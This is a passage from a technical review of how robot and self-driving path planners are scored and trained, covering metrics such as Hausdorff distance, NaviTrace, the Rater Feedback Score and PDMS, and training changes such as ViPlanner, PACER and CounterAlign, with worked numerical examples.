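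Cercola and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting a hazard and acting on it. They trained a simple decoder to tell from Alpamayo's visual activity whether an obstacle stood in the lane. It scored 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 m ahead, Alpamayo produced plans that ran into it. The information had reached the network, so better cameras would not have fixed the problem. A decoder can pick up information that the rest of the network never uses, so its success alone doesn't show that the information affects the plan.

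The team then checked whether the model could brake at all. Alpamayo builds a path in small steps, starting from noise. At each step, they nudged the path to keep it from passing a safe stopping point, without changing the network's weights. When the nudge used the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining failures were at 8 m. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake for a stopped car, collisions fell from 13 to none. A strong enough nudge might make almost any path generator stop, so this is modest evidence about the model's own abilities.

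A more informative version used the model's own visual activity. The team trained a small network to estimate from that activity whether there was an obstacle and how far away, then used the estimates to set the stopping point. At the new CARLA sites, the share of plans that hit the obstacle fell from 65.0% to 11.7%, which shows that the model already contained nearly all the information needed to stop in time. The trained network did not transfer to the simulator built from real recordings. Even after retraining there, it distinguished vehicles from empty road better than stopped vehicles from moving ones.

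## Which scores detect a path that is close to the demonstration but wrong?

Testing a planner by altering its inputs requires a specially prepared scene for each question. Scoring requires only the planner's output and something to compare it with, so most published rankings of planners use scores. Purely geometric scores have the weaknesses described earlier, which are most serious when success is also defined as closeness to the demonstration.

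### Closeness as the definition of good manners

SCAND contains 8.7 hours of robot driving recorded on the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. Four people steered a wheeled robot and a four-legged one among pedestrians, trying to be considerate. In *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) used the recordings to measure how considerate existing planners are. At each moment, they gave the planner a goal 10 m ahead on the path the person had taken. They called the plan socially compliant if its Hausdorff distance to that path was below a small threshold.

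With a threshold of 1 m, over 80% of the plans from move_base passed. This widely used planner finds the route with the lowest total penalty on a map of obstacles and has no special rules for people. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024) reports results for three planners that do have such rules. Two passed in about 75% of scenes. The third, move_base with an added "social layer" that raises the penalty for crossing the ground around each person, passed in only 60%.

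Raj and colleagues conclude that ordinary planners already behave acceptably in most situations. That is plausible, because on an empty campus path any sensible planner goes roughly where a person would. The planners strayed more than 3 m from the person's path in about 5% of scenes. Raj and colleagues examined 50 of these scenes, which often required a kind of reasoning the planners lack. In one, a queue of people blocked the way, and the robot should have approached slowly and expected them to make room.

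But the score may also miss bad behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator passes 1.2 m from a pedestrian and the planner passes 0.3 m away. The paths are 0.9 m apart, so the plan counts as compliant. Hausdorff distance also ignores time, so a robot that pushes in front of someone gets a perfect score if it follows the same path as a demonstrator who waited.

Even a plan that ignores people can pass the test easily. If the demonstrated path to a goal 10 m away is a circular arc, a straight line to the goal stays within 1 m of it as long as the arc turns through no more than about 45 degrees in total. Raj and colleagues did not test a straight line, so it is unclear how close it would have come to the 80%.

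The low figure for the social layer also has two possible explanations. The robot may have given people more room than the demonstrators did, which those people might have liked. Or the layer, which the researchers left at its default settings, may have caused pointless detours. The distance to the recorded path would be the same in either case.

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded path may not be the only considerate one. Karnan tested this with two demonstrators who drove the same road, training a network to identify the driver from ten seconds of data. The network was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and Karnan concludes that there is more than one compliant style. The evidence is thin because it comes from 16 drives and because the network could have used the laser scans in its input to recognise the particular drive instead of the driver.

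Of two planners tested, people rated the one whose paths were closer to the demonstrations as more socially compliant. In *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022), which introduced the recordings, 14 people met a robot that had to get past them. On average, they rated move_base 2.86 out of 5 for social compliance and a planner trained on SCAND by behaviour cloning 4.39. Karnan reports that the cloned planner's average Hausdorff distance from the demonstrations was 0.26, compared with 1.25 for move_base.

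The ratings do not settle how to interpret the 80%, because none of them cover the recorded scenes that passed the 1 m test. Both rated encounters put a person directly in the robot's way, so they show that move_base lacks a skill but not how often a robot on campus needs it. In a later study by Raj and colleagues, the wheeled robot running move_base had an average questionnaire score of 2.66 when a person approached head-on, 3.98 at an intersection and 4.08 at a doorway. Even a planner without social rules can therefore seem polite in some encounters staged to test manners.

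When Karnan compared the planners' speed and turning commands with the demonstrator's, move_base's compliance fell to 60% of scenes. This percentage is not directly comparable with the one for path distance, because that threshold is in metres and this one mixes speed with turning rate. However, the curve of results jumps at a difference of about 1.6, which was roughly the robots' top speed in m/s. This suggests that in many scenes either the planner or the demonstrator was standing still while the other moved at full speed.

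*ACME* (2026) describes a larger collection of recordings from several countries and repeats the comparison with goals 5 m ahead. The Hausdorff distances are much the same on ACME, SCAND and a third dataset, but the planner failed about twice as often per minute on ACME as on SCAND, which had the next highest rate. This supports the view that the distance does not reflect difficulty. However, most failures occurred because a pedestrian was standing at the goal. These failures are partly a product of the test, since the demonstrator reached that spot only after the pedestrian had moved on. If the planner returned no path in those cases, they could not have raised the average distance.

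### Adding the endpoint and the ground

One remedy is to keep the path distance and add terms for what it leaves out. *NaviTrace* (Windecker, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this in a test for vision-language models. The model receives a photograph, an instruction such as "Go to the red car" and a type of traveller (pedestrian, legged robot, wheeled robot or cyclist), and answers with a path drawn on the image. The test has 1,000 scenes and more than 3,000 hand-drawn reference paths, including alternatives where two routes are equally good.

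The error of a path $T$, given the set of reference paths $\mathcal{G}$, is

$$E(T)=\min_{T'\in\mathcal{G}}\big[\text{DTW}(T,T')+\text{FDE}(T,T')\big]+\text{Penalty}(T)$$

All distances are in pixels. To compute the penalty, an image model labels every pixel with a class such as sidewalk or water, and a table assigns each class a value. The penalty is the average value of the pixels along the path. Windecker and colleagues set the values by hand for each type of traveller. For a pedestrian, a sidewalk is 0, a curb 200, a road 400, open terrain or vegetation 800, and water 1,000. For a cyclist, the road is 0 and the sidewalk 400. These values are fixed in advance, whereas the off-road cost ratio takes its values from the map under test, so a planner gains nothing here by treating all ground alike.

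The error is then rescaled:

$$\text{Score}=100\times\frac{3234.75-E(T)}{3234.75}$$

The constant is the average error of a vertical line through the middle of the image. That line therefore scores 0, a perfect path scores 100, and anything worse than the line scores below 0.

### A path across the grass

Suppose a pavement curves around a lawn. The demonstrated path follows the pavement through the image points (500, 900), (460, 800), (440, 700), (460, 600) and (500, 500). The plan goes straight to the same goal through (500, 900), (500, 800), (500, 700), (500, 600) and (500, 500), and half of it lies on the lawn.

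The gaps between matching points are 0, 40, 60, 40 and 0 pixels, so

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{0+40+60+40+0}{5}=28\qquad \text{DTW}=0+40+60+40+0=140\qquad \text{FDE}=0$$

No other alignment gives a lower DTW, because each point of the plan is already paired with the nearest point of the demonstration. The plan is 400 pixels long. If 200 of those pixels are on grass, at 800 each, and the rest are on pavement, then

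$$\text{Penalty}=\frac{200\times 800+200\times 0}{400}=400\qquad E=140+0+400=540\qquad \text{Score}=83.3$$

Three variations help to interpret that score. The first paves the whole area. The second adds the midpoints to both paths, giving each nine points instead of five. The third keeps the plan on the pavement but has it swing wide on the side away from the lawn, with gaps of 0, 200, 240, 200 and 0 pixels.

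| Path | ADE | DTW | FDE | Penalty | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, all paved | 28 | 140 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 95.7 |
| Straight, half on grass | 28 | 140 | 0 | 400 | 540 | 83.3 |
| Straight, half on grass, nine points | 31 | 280 | 0 | 400 | 680 | 79.0 |
| Wide detour, all paved | 128 | 640 | 0 | 0 | 640 | 80.2 |

ADE and DTW are identical for the first two paths, but the NaviTrace score is 12.4 points lower for the one that crosses grass, so its penalty does detect the fault. However, the path across the grass still scores higher than the harmless detour, and higher than the human experts' average of 75.40 over the whole test.

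Drawing more points reduces the penalty's share of the error, from 74% with five points to 59% with nine. DTW doubles here because it is a sum, while the penalty stays at 400 because it is an average. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed a fix. It divides DTW by the number of points in the reference path, which gives 28 and 31 in the two grass examples, and then by a distance that counts as success. A negative exponential turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.

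The NaviTrace penalty excludes pixels within a tolerance band around the reference path, so small deviations incur no penalty. If the band extended 60 pixels to each side in the example, the plan would incur no penalty and score 95.7. The band is reasonable for hand-drawn paths, but it also exempts the wrong paths that are closest to the right one.

The band has a different effect in a mountain meadow, where all the ground may have the same label. The penalty of 800 then applies to every pixel outside the band but not to the reference path, so it acts as another measure of distance.

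### How little the penalty adds

Windecker and colleagues checked their score against a person's ranking of paths, using rank correlation, where 1 means identical order.

| Score | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Root mean squared distance | 0.8167 |
| Discrete Fréchet distance | 0.8310 |
| DTW | 0.8417 |
| DTW and endpoint error | 0.8656 |
| DTW, endpoint error and surface penalty | 0.8707 |
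| The same, with surfaces labelled by hand | 0.8723 |

The endpoint term adds 0.024 and the surface penalty only 0.005. Windecker and colleagues call the 0.005 a clear gain, but they give no margin of error, and a difference that small could be noise. Better labels would not help much, since labelling the surfaces by hand adds less than 0.002.

The ranked paths were an equal mixture of human answers, model answers, simple baselines and deliberately flawed paths. Most of the bad paths were probably also far from the reference, so distance alone gets most of the order right. The small gain therefore does not show that people care little about surfaces. A sharper test would use pairs of paths at the same distance from the reference, one on good ground and one on bad.

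Ilharco and colleagues also found that people's rankings favoured their DTW score, which agreed with the rankings better than average deviation did in 254 comparisons and worse in 12. But the raters saw lines on a randomly generated grid with no terrain, so they could judge only shape. The result supports DTW as a measure of shape but doesn't show that a path with a good DTW score is safe.

The baselines show how much of a NaviTrace score is available without any knowledge of the ground:

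| Source of the path | Given the goal point? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the goal, joined by a straight line | no | 29.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 34.38 |
| Straight line | yes | 51.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 56.55 |
| Human experts | no | 75.40 |

A straight line to the known goal beats the best model in the paper by 17.5 points. When the model is given the same goal, it beats the line by less than 5 points. The differences between these planners' scores therefore come mostly from finding the goal, and you can tell little from a ranking by total score about which planners stay off the grass. The human experts had to find the goal themselves and still scored 23.5 points more than the line, so a planner that understands the scene could also score higher than the line.

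These results cover eight models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Mistral Medium 3.1, Qwen 2.5 VL, Qwen 3 VL and Gemma 3. They don't show how current models perform. The test has a public leaderboard with hidden answers. The OWN 2026 Workshop invited new entries to its *NaviTrace Leaderboard* (2026) challenge from 13 May to 3 July 2026.

Counting faults separately also shows why a path scored low, which a single total hides. *WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) sent a simulated robot on long routes through Zurich's old town and counted how often it left the sidewalk or crosswalk. Planners that steer towards satellite-navigation waypoints did so about ten times as often as the paper's own system, which follows directions in words. The paper points out that a robot can reach every waypoint and still leave the sidewalk or crosswalk. Karnan's off-road experiments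 likewise report each path's Hausdorff distance separately from the share of the path that follows the operator's terrain preferences.

### Comparing a plan with rated alternatives

NaviTrace's penalty table covers only faults its designers thought of. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score is instead based on people's judgments of particular paths. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the score along with 4,021 driving recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a cyclist losing control.

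For each scene, trained raters choose three different five-second paths from a computer-generated selection and score each out of 10. They deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three must score 6 or more, meaning it is good enough to drive.

The score compares the plan with the rated paths at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Around each rated path lies a rectangle called the trust region. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, its limits are:

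| Time ahead | Sideways | Along the road |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 s | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

The limits shrink at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 m/s. If the plan is inside the region, it receives the path's full mark $s$. Outside, the mark decays:

$$s\times 0.1^{\,\max(r-1,\,0)}\qquad\text{where}\qquad r=\max\left\{\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{side}}}{\tau_{\text{side}}}\right\}$$

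Here $\Delta$ is the plan's distance from the rated path in each direction, and $\tau$ is the limit. The best result from the three paths is used at each moment. The two results are then averaged, and any average below 4 is raised to 4.

Suppose a fast car's plan runs 1.5 m to the side of a path marked 10, and the other two rated paths are far away. At 3 seconds, $r$ is 1.5 and the mark falls to $10\times 0.1^{0.5}=3.2$. At 5 seconds, 1.5 m is within the limit, so the mark stays at 10. The final score is 6.6.

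Unlike ADE, this design allows more than one right answer. If raters gave high marks to both braking and changing lanes, either plan can score well. It also works when the software has no label for the hazard, because a person has looked at the scene.

The score is much less able to catch a plan that is nearly right. Suppose a box is lying on the road, and a path that swerves 0.9 m to clear it is marked 10, while a path that goes straight on and hits it is marked 4. A plan to go straight on matches the bad path exactly, but it gets 10 because it is also within 1.0 m of the good path and the score keeps the better result. The margin is wider along the road, where stopping 4 m later than the best path does not lower the score at 3 seconds. Raters pick paths that represent different manoeuvres, so the score should separate braking from swerving well enough. It cannot distinguish clearing an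 obstacle by a few centimetres from hitting it, and it does not check what the car does before 3 seconds.

The floor of 4 also has a drawback, because it can give an unfamiliar path the same score as a bad one. A plan that turns right where all three rated paths turn left gets 4, and so does a plan that matches only a path marked 2. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a fast plan that passes between a rated lane change and a rated path that stays in lane also gets 4, though the raters never judged that plan.

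Across 19 planners submitted to Waymo's public ranking, better average displacement error (ADE) correlated only mildly with a better Rater Feedback Score. WayNet had one of the best ADEs, 2.8 m, but a lower rater score than most. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many others but one of the highest rater scores. These results show that the two scores measure different things, but not which of them better predicts good driving, although Xu and colleagues say the results confirm the need for the Rater Feedback Score.

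Their direct evidence for the score is modest. They trained a basic planner on rare scenes, gave it more cameras and let it sample several plans, all of which should help in rare situations. The score rose with each change, from 7.14 to 7.39 overall. They report no closed-loop test alongside these figures. The six submitted planners that Xu and colleagues describe in detail also score close together, between 7.54 and 7.99, so the ranking rests on small differences.

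### Simulating the next four seconds

NAVSIM, whose results appeared in earlier sections, dispenses with the demonstrated path. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, score what happens to the plan in the benchmark's four-second simulation:

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

- NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user.
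- DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise.
- EP is progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- TTC is 0 if the car would soon hit something by holding its speed and direction, and 1 otherwise.
- C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits.

Because the first two terms multiply the rest, good progress cannot make up for a crash. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and has no other fault scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the same plan ran 30 cm further to the right and put a wheel over the edge of the road, it would score 0. If it used the next lane safely, 3 m from the human driver's path, it would still score 0.92. ADE would rank the plan with a wheel off the road above the one in the next lane. The path across the lawn would also score 0 if the map marks the lawn as outside the drivable area.

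To test PDMS, Dauner and colleagues ran 151 planners, 37 rule-based and 114 learned, through 396 scenes in the nuPlan simulator. They compared PDMS and nuPlan's open-loop score, which both take little compute, with the full closed-loop result over 15 seconds. PDMS agreed better with the closed-loop result, both overall and within each of the five types of planner, and its correlation was always positive. The paper charts the correlations but doesn't list their values.

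Some of this agreement arises because PDMS is a simplified version of nuPlan's closed-loop score, so the two reward the same things. Agreement also improved when the closed-loop run was cut from 15 seconds to 4, which made the tests more alike. The experiment is good evidence that a short simulation can replace a longer one of the same kind, but weaker evidence that a high score means good driving on a real road.

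The choice of scenes matters as much as the formula. On unfiltered recordings, a planner that held the car's speed and direction constant scored 79 out of 100, and human drivers scored 91. Dauner and colleagues then removed the scenes where this planner scored above 80 or the human scored below 80. The planner's score fell to 22 and the human's rose to 95. On the filtered test set, a network that receives only ego status scored 65.6 and planners with sensors scored 83.4 to 84.0, so the score separates them much more clearly than displacement error does on nuScenes. Even so, the planner in *Driving on Memory* scored nearly as well with only old images of the street.

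A simulated score can measure only what its map and labels contain. Xu and colleagues note that NAVSIM requires the position and future path of every road user, which is impractical for a flock of birds. They add that it heavily penalises leaving the road, even when that is a reasonable way to avoid an accident. Dauner and colleagues list other things the score leaves out, including most collisions from behind, stop signs and traffic lights, so a plan loses no points for running a red light at an empty junction.

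## Which changes to training reduce the failure?

A rule that penalizes a plan for leaving the road can be used in training as well as in scoring. Earlier sections described planners that train on both recorded paths and rules like this: arm planners with a collision loss, off-road cost maps with terrain priors, and dGPMP2 with its obstacle term. Other researchers have dropped the recorded path from the loss, limited the planner's inputs, or changed its training examples.

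### Replacing the recorded path with a task cost

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *iPlanner*, trained a planner for a legged robot without any demonstrations. The network receives one depth image and a goal position. A training step works as follows:

1. The network proposes a few key points on the way to the goal and estimates the probability that the path will hit something.
2. A smooth curve joins the key points.
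3. The training program looks up each point of the curve on a cost map of the surroundings, which the team built beforehand from many depth images. The cost is high at obstacles and falls off smoothly around them.
4. The program adds up the loss:

$$\mathcal{F}=\alpha\,C_{\text{obstacle}}+\beta\,C_{\text{goal}}+\gamma\,C_{\text{motion}}+L_{\text{collision}}$$

5. Because the cost map is smooth, the loss has a useful slope, and backpropagation adjusts the network to shift the key points towards cheaper ground.

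$C_{\text{obstacle}}$ is the cost along the curve, and $C_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance from its end to the goal. $C_{\text{motion}}$ grows when the stretches between key points are uneven or add up to more than the straight-line distance. $L_{\text{collision}}$ penalises a wrong estimate of the collision probability. After training, the robot plans from the depth image alone, without the cost map, and stops if the estimated probability of a collision reaches one half.

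Yang and colleagues tested iPlanner in four kinds of simulated environments it had not seen. A failed run scored 0, and a successful run scored the shortest possible path length divided by the length travelled. iPlanner averaged 89.5%, compared with 71.2% for a planner trained by reinforcement learning and 47.8% for a network trained to copy paths. The loss does not explain all of the gap between iPlanner and the copying network, because the copying network came from work on fast-flying drones and also differs in design and training data.

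None of these tests involved ground that looks passable but isn't. iPlanner's input contains only depth and its cost map contains only obstacles, so it can't distinguish a flat road from a flat pavement.

*ViPlanner* (Roth, Nubert and colleagues, 2023) kept this training loop and added the missing information. A separate network labels each pixel of the camera image with one of 30 classes, and the cost map assigns each class a penalty. Pavements, crosswalks and stairs have no penalty, gravel, grass and road have intermediate ones, and people, walls and water have the highest. The loss uses the penalties along the middle of the path and on both sides, to allow for the robot's width.

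The team retrained iPlanner on the same data and also trained a version of ViPlanner without the class labels. Each planner attempted 500 random routes in each of three simulated settings:

| Setting | Planner | Average price of the ground | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | iPlanner | 1.17 | 79.6% |
| Town | ViPlanner, shape only | 1.06 | 95.9% |
| Town | ViPlanner, shape and classes | 0.69 | 87.8% |
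| Warehouse | iPlanner | 1.79 | 86.6% |
| Warehouse | ViPlanner, shape only | 1.64 | 88.7% |
| Warehouse | ViPlanner, shape and classes | 0.96 | 85.6% |
| Homes | iPlanner | 1.29 | 55.4% |
| Homes | ViPlanner, shape only | 1.27 | 71.1% |
| Homes | ViPlanner, shape and classes | 1.19 | 71.6% |

The paper reports that path cost fell by 38% in the town and the warehouse, which matches the comparison with the shape-only version. Against iPlanner, the average reduction is about 44%. The shape-only comparison is more informative because it isolates the effect of the class labels.

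The labels helped where shape alone doesn't reveal which areas to avoid, as on a flat road or a marked work area on a warehouse floor. In homes, where most obstacles are solid, they lowered the penalty by only 6%. The planner also left more routes unfinished with the labels, which Roth and colleagues attribute to its caution around heavily penalized ground. The score uses the same penalties as the training, so it shows that the planner learned them but not that they are right.

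The designer has to choose the terrain penalties and the loss weights. Suppose the goal is 10 m away and half of the straight path lies on a road with a penalty of 1.5, so the average penalty along the path is 0.75. A path that keeps to the pavement has a penalty of 0 but is 4 m longer, which adds about $4\gamma$ to the loss. The pavement path has the lower loss only if $4\gamma$ is less than $0.75\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the weight on the terrain penalty. A demonstrator who took the pavement would have shown which path to prefer on this street, but without demonstrations, the designer's choice of a penalty and two weights decides this for every street. Roth and colleagues list removing these hand-set values as future work.

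### Learning the prices from people

*Visual Representation Learning for Preference-Aware Path Planning* (Sikand, Rabiee et al., 2021) introduces a simple way to guess which ground a demonstrator avoided, which the recorded path doesn't show. For each demonstration, the method, VRL-PAP, searches for a shorter path between the same endpoints that is free of solid obstacles. If one exists and the person still took the longer route, the ground on the shorter path was probably undesirable.

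The method cuts small patches of ground out of the camera images, some from the driven path and some from parts of the shorter path well away from it. One network learns to describe the patches, so that two views of the same spot get similar descriptions and avoided ground gets a different one. A second network turns the description into a cost $c$, with the loss

$$\max\{\,c(\text{driven})-c(\text{avoided})+\delta,\ 0\,\}$$

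The loss is zero once the cost assigned to avoided ground exceeds the cost assigned to driven ground by at least $\delta$. Training does not require terrain labels such as "grass" or "gravel".

Maximum margin planning also compares the demonstration with an alternative, but VRL-PAP adds a filter that discards any demonstration with no shorter obstacle-free alternative. In the flower-bed example, it would discard the nine straight walks and train the network only on the tenth. But if the person stepped aside for a passing cyclist, VRL-PAP would wrongly count clean pavement as avoided ground.

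Sikand and colleagues drove a wheeled robot along four campus routes that included pavement, dirt, grass and shrubs. The demonstrations came from the same area but from other routes. Adding up the averages for the four routes gives:

| Planner | Time on undesirable ground | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 119 s | 21 |
| Terrain classes from a trained network | 29.5 s | 12.5 |
| Obstacles, with a hand-drawn map of good paths | 5.5 s | 2.5 |
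| VRL-PAP | 0 s | 0 |

These scenes are the right kind because the obstacle planner had a clear way across the grass and took it. Time on bad ground is also more informative here than distance from the human path. On one route, the planner with the hand-drawn map stayed slightly closer to the human path than VRL-PAP did (a Hausdorff distance of 1.32 m against 1.37 m) but needed an intervention. The experiment did not include a planner trained on path similarity, so it cannot show how much the filter adds.

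VRL-PAP drove the robot over gravel, which none of its demonstrations had covered. Adding three demonstrations, 47 seconds of driving in total, taught it to avoid gravel.

*PACER* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2024) removed even that retraining. Its network takes an overhead image of the ground and three pairs of small terrain pictures, with the preferred one marked in each pair, and returns a cost map that follows those preferences. The team trained it first with one sensible order of preference (such as concrete before grass before bushes), then added shuffled orders, and then added artificial textures painted over the real ground.

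To test it, they planned routes over aerial photographs, once with the usual preferences and once with every pair reversed. The picture stays the same in the two tests but the right route changes. The table gives the share of the route that lay on the most preferred kinds of ground:

| Training | Known places, usual order | Known places, reversed | New places, usual order | New places, reversed |
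|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order only | 96% | 19% | 61% | 23% |
| Also shuffled orders | 71% | 69% | 65% | 40% |
| Also artificial textures | 77% | 70% | 88% | 66% |

The network in the first row had learned to ignore the stated preferences, because they never changed in training. It still did very well on familiar ground with familiar preferences. Shuffling the preference orders in training made this shortcut useless, but it also lowered the result on the easiest test from 96% to 77%. A developer who looked only at that column would have thought the change made the network worse.

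Mao and colleagues avoided Hausdorff distance in these tests because several good routes may lead to the same goal. In 20 trials at four campus sites, a real robot reached the goal without touching undesirable ground 19 times with PACER, 12 times with a terrain classifier and 6 times with an earlier method that learns from patches. The cameras-only design assumes flat ground, so PACER can't avoid a concrete kerb. It also needs relevant pictures. In new places, when it was given preferences about unrelated terrain, 44% of its route lay on the least preferred ground.

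VRL-PAP and PACER both learn the order of preference among kinds of ground more than how much worse one kind is than another. Mao and colleagues write that the scale of the costs doesn't matter as long as the order is right. That holds for a choice between two patches but not for a detour, as the two bed costs in the earlier two-route example showed. PACER's training spaces the costs evenly, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for five kinds of ground, so a person can't express that they mind puddles a little and flower beds a lot.

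### Limiting the easy input

PlanTF guards against the ego-status shortcut by randomly hiding that input during training. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same shortcut with AdaptiveAD, which builds on VAD. One branch builds its overhead view of the scene without ego status and proposes a plan. A second branch proposes a plan using ego status, and a third part combines the two plans.

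AdaptiveAD's average path error on nuScenes was 0.47 m, against 0.61 m for VAD, and its collision rate was 0.12% against 0.28%. To measure reliance, the team fed both trained planners a false speed:

| Speed given to the planner | VAD, path error | AdaptiveAD, path error | VAD, Bench2Drive score | AdaptiveAD, Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Half | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.2 | 45.8 |
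| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.6 | 19.9 |

AdaptiveAD, Tang and colleagues' design, is a better planner than VAD at every speed tested, but it depends on the speed input nearly as much. Setting the speed to zero multiplied VAD's error by 9.1 and AdaptiveAD's by 8.7, and it lowered each planner's closed-loop score by almost 30 points. The two separated clearly only at an absurd 100 m/s, where VAD's error was 14.93 m and AdaptiveAD's was 5.06 m. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the design significantly suppresses the shortcut.

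It is also unclear which part of the design helped. Splitting the network into branches raised the path error from 0.57 m to 0.62 m, though it lowered the collision rate. The gains in path accuracy came from later additions. One of these trains the scene branch to reproduce features of the branch that has ego status, which could leak the vehicle's speed into the scene branch. Tang and colleagues argue that any such leak is negligible, but they did not measure it.

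The paper's only evidence of how the planners react to an obstacle when the speed is correct is a picture of one scene, in which AdaptiveAD goes around a stopped vehicle and VAD does not.

### Adding examples in which the old movement is wrong

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PERTURBOT*, changed the data for a robot arm and left the loss alone. They started from the vision-language-action policy $\pi_{0.5}$ and made three changes:

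- They edited plausible distracting objects into the view of the wrist camera, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded movement stayed correct.
- They replaced some short instructions with detailed ones that name the object's colour, position and grasp point.
- They added pieces of random and failed movements, each with a new instruction that describes what the arm really did.

The real-robot test used 50 stored layouts that were not used in training. In each layout, the arm had to put a named object into a named container, and each policy had one attempt. Two further tests of 50 trials each checked for shortcuts: reaching for a distractor near the wrist camera, and lifting the hand after it had closed without grasping an object.

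| Training | Success | Took the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% ± 14 | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% ± 14 | 66% | 80% |
| Distractors added | 52% ± 14 | 36% | 80% |
| Detailed instructions added | 54% ± 14 | 62% | 78% |
| Relabelled movements added | 56% ± 14 | 64% | 44% |
| All three | 84% ± 10 | 20% | 24% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% ± 12 | 12% | 88% |

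The margins are 95% intervals in percentage points. The rise from 42% to 84% is well outside them, but the rises to 52%, 54% and 56% are not, so the success rates alone can't show that any single change works. The shortcut tests give better evidence for the distractors and the relabelled movements, because each of these changes roughly halved one kind of failure and barely affected the other. Liu and colleagues also report success rates for blocks of ten layouts, but the margins there are 15 to 30 points, too wide for comparisons to mean much.

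Here the gain was shown in cases where the old movement is wrong. Such a test also needs a counterpart in which the distractor is the correct object, as the last row of the table shows. An arm without a wrist camera rarely chose the distractor by mistake, but when the instruction named that object, the arm picked it in only 48% of trials. The policy trained on all three changes picked it in 90%.

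Doubling the demonstrations raised success by only 6 points, but the team kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model trained on each recording half as many times. With the three changes in place, the same doubling raised success from 84% to 96%. The changes require annotation and a supply of failed attempts. They also can't teach the arm to recover from an empty grasp unless someone has recorded a recovery.

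*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) makes wrong examples from correct ones by pairing a recorded movement, such as lifting a spoon out of a bowl, with a different instruction from the same dataset. A network learns to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. Some instructions share part of a movement, so the method leaves out near-identical instructions and treats other doubtful pairs as unlabelled, much as the off-road corridor loss treats undriven ground. A second network learns to distinguish the expert's movements from the policy's.

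The outputs of the two networks are the reward for offline reinforcement learning, which trains the policy on recordings without moving the robot. The policy still copies the expert's movements, but gives more weight to those with higher rewards.

On LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark that exposed memorised movements, CounterAlign raised success in tests where repeating a memorised movement fails. Success rose from 19% to 51% in one group of tasks when objects were moved, and from 17% to 46% in another when the request was changed. Success changed little when instructions were reworded. When appearance was altered, it fell in two groups, from 89% to 80% and from 90% to 82%, but drops of this size could be chance in 100 trials.

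Relabelling examples with wrong instructions accounts for less than half of the gain. Averaged over the four groups and both hard changes, success was 26% for ordinary imitation, 34% for reinforcement learning without relabelling, and 41% for the full method. For moved objects, the group with the largest rise succeeded 49% of the time without relabelling and 51% with it. Relabelling helped most with changed requests, as one would expect from examples that teach a network to recognise when words and movement don't match.

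On a real robot, CounterAlign did better than $\pi_{0.5}$ on all four tasks, for example 85% against 60% at putting dishes in a rack. The test had ten trials per task and varied only the objects' positions, mostly by small amounts.

### Letting something other than imitation choose the path

A planner can also generate many paths and choose among them by a learned cost. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, sample 512 paths that the car could physically drive in the next three seconds. A network gives each one a cost, and training requires the human driver's path to be cheaper than sampled path $i$ by a margin $m_i$:

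$$\max\{\,0,\ C^{*}-C_i+m_i\,\}$$

$C^*$ is the cost of the human path and $C_i$ is the cost of the sampled path. As in maximum margin planning, the margin depends on how far the sample departs from the human path, but here it also rises sharply if the sample hits something or leaves the road, even when the two paths are close. The planner then blends the cheapest samples within each kind of manoeuvre and picks the cheapest blend. Training still includes imitation, because two other loss terms pull the chosen path towards the human one.

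The team compared three margins, on nuScenes and on 465 recordings of German traffic that played no part in training:

| What the margin depends on | nuScenes, path error | nuScenes, collisions | German recordings, path error | German recordings, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the human path | 0.72 m | 0.20% | 2.36 m | 1.71% |
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.88 m | 0.11% | 2.34 m | 1.48% |
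| All of these | 0.71 m | 0.07% | 2.31 m | 0.68% |

This comparison is unusually well controlled because only the margin changes. With the full margin, collisions fell by more than half but the path error hardly changed, so a score based on distance would have missed the improvement. The nuScenes rates reflect only a handful of plans with collisions, so the German figures are stronger evidence. SparseDrive-S, which predicts waypoints directly, had a lower path error on nuScenes (0.61 m) and about the same collision rate (0.08%).

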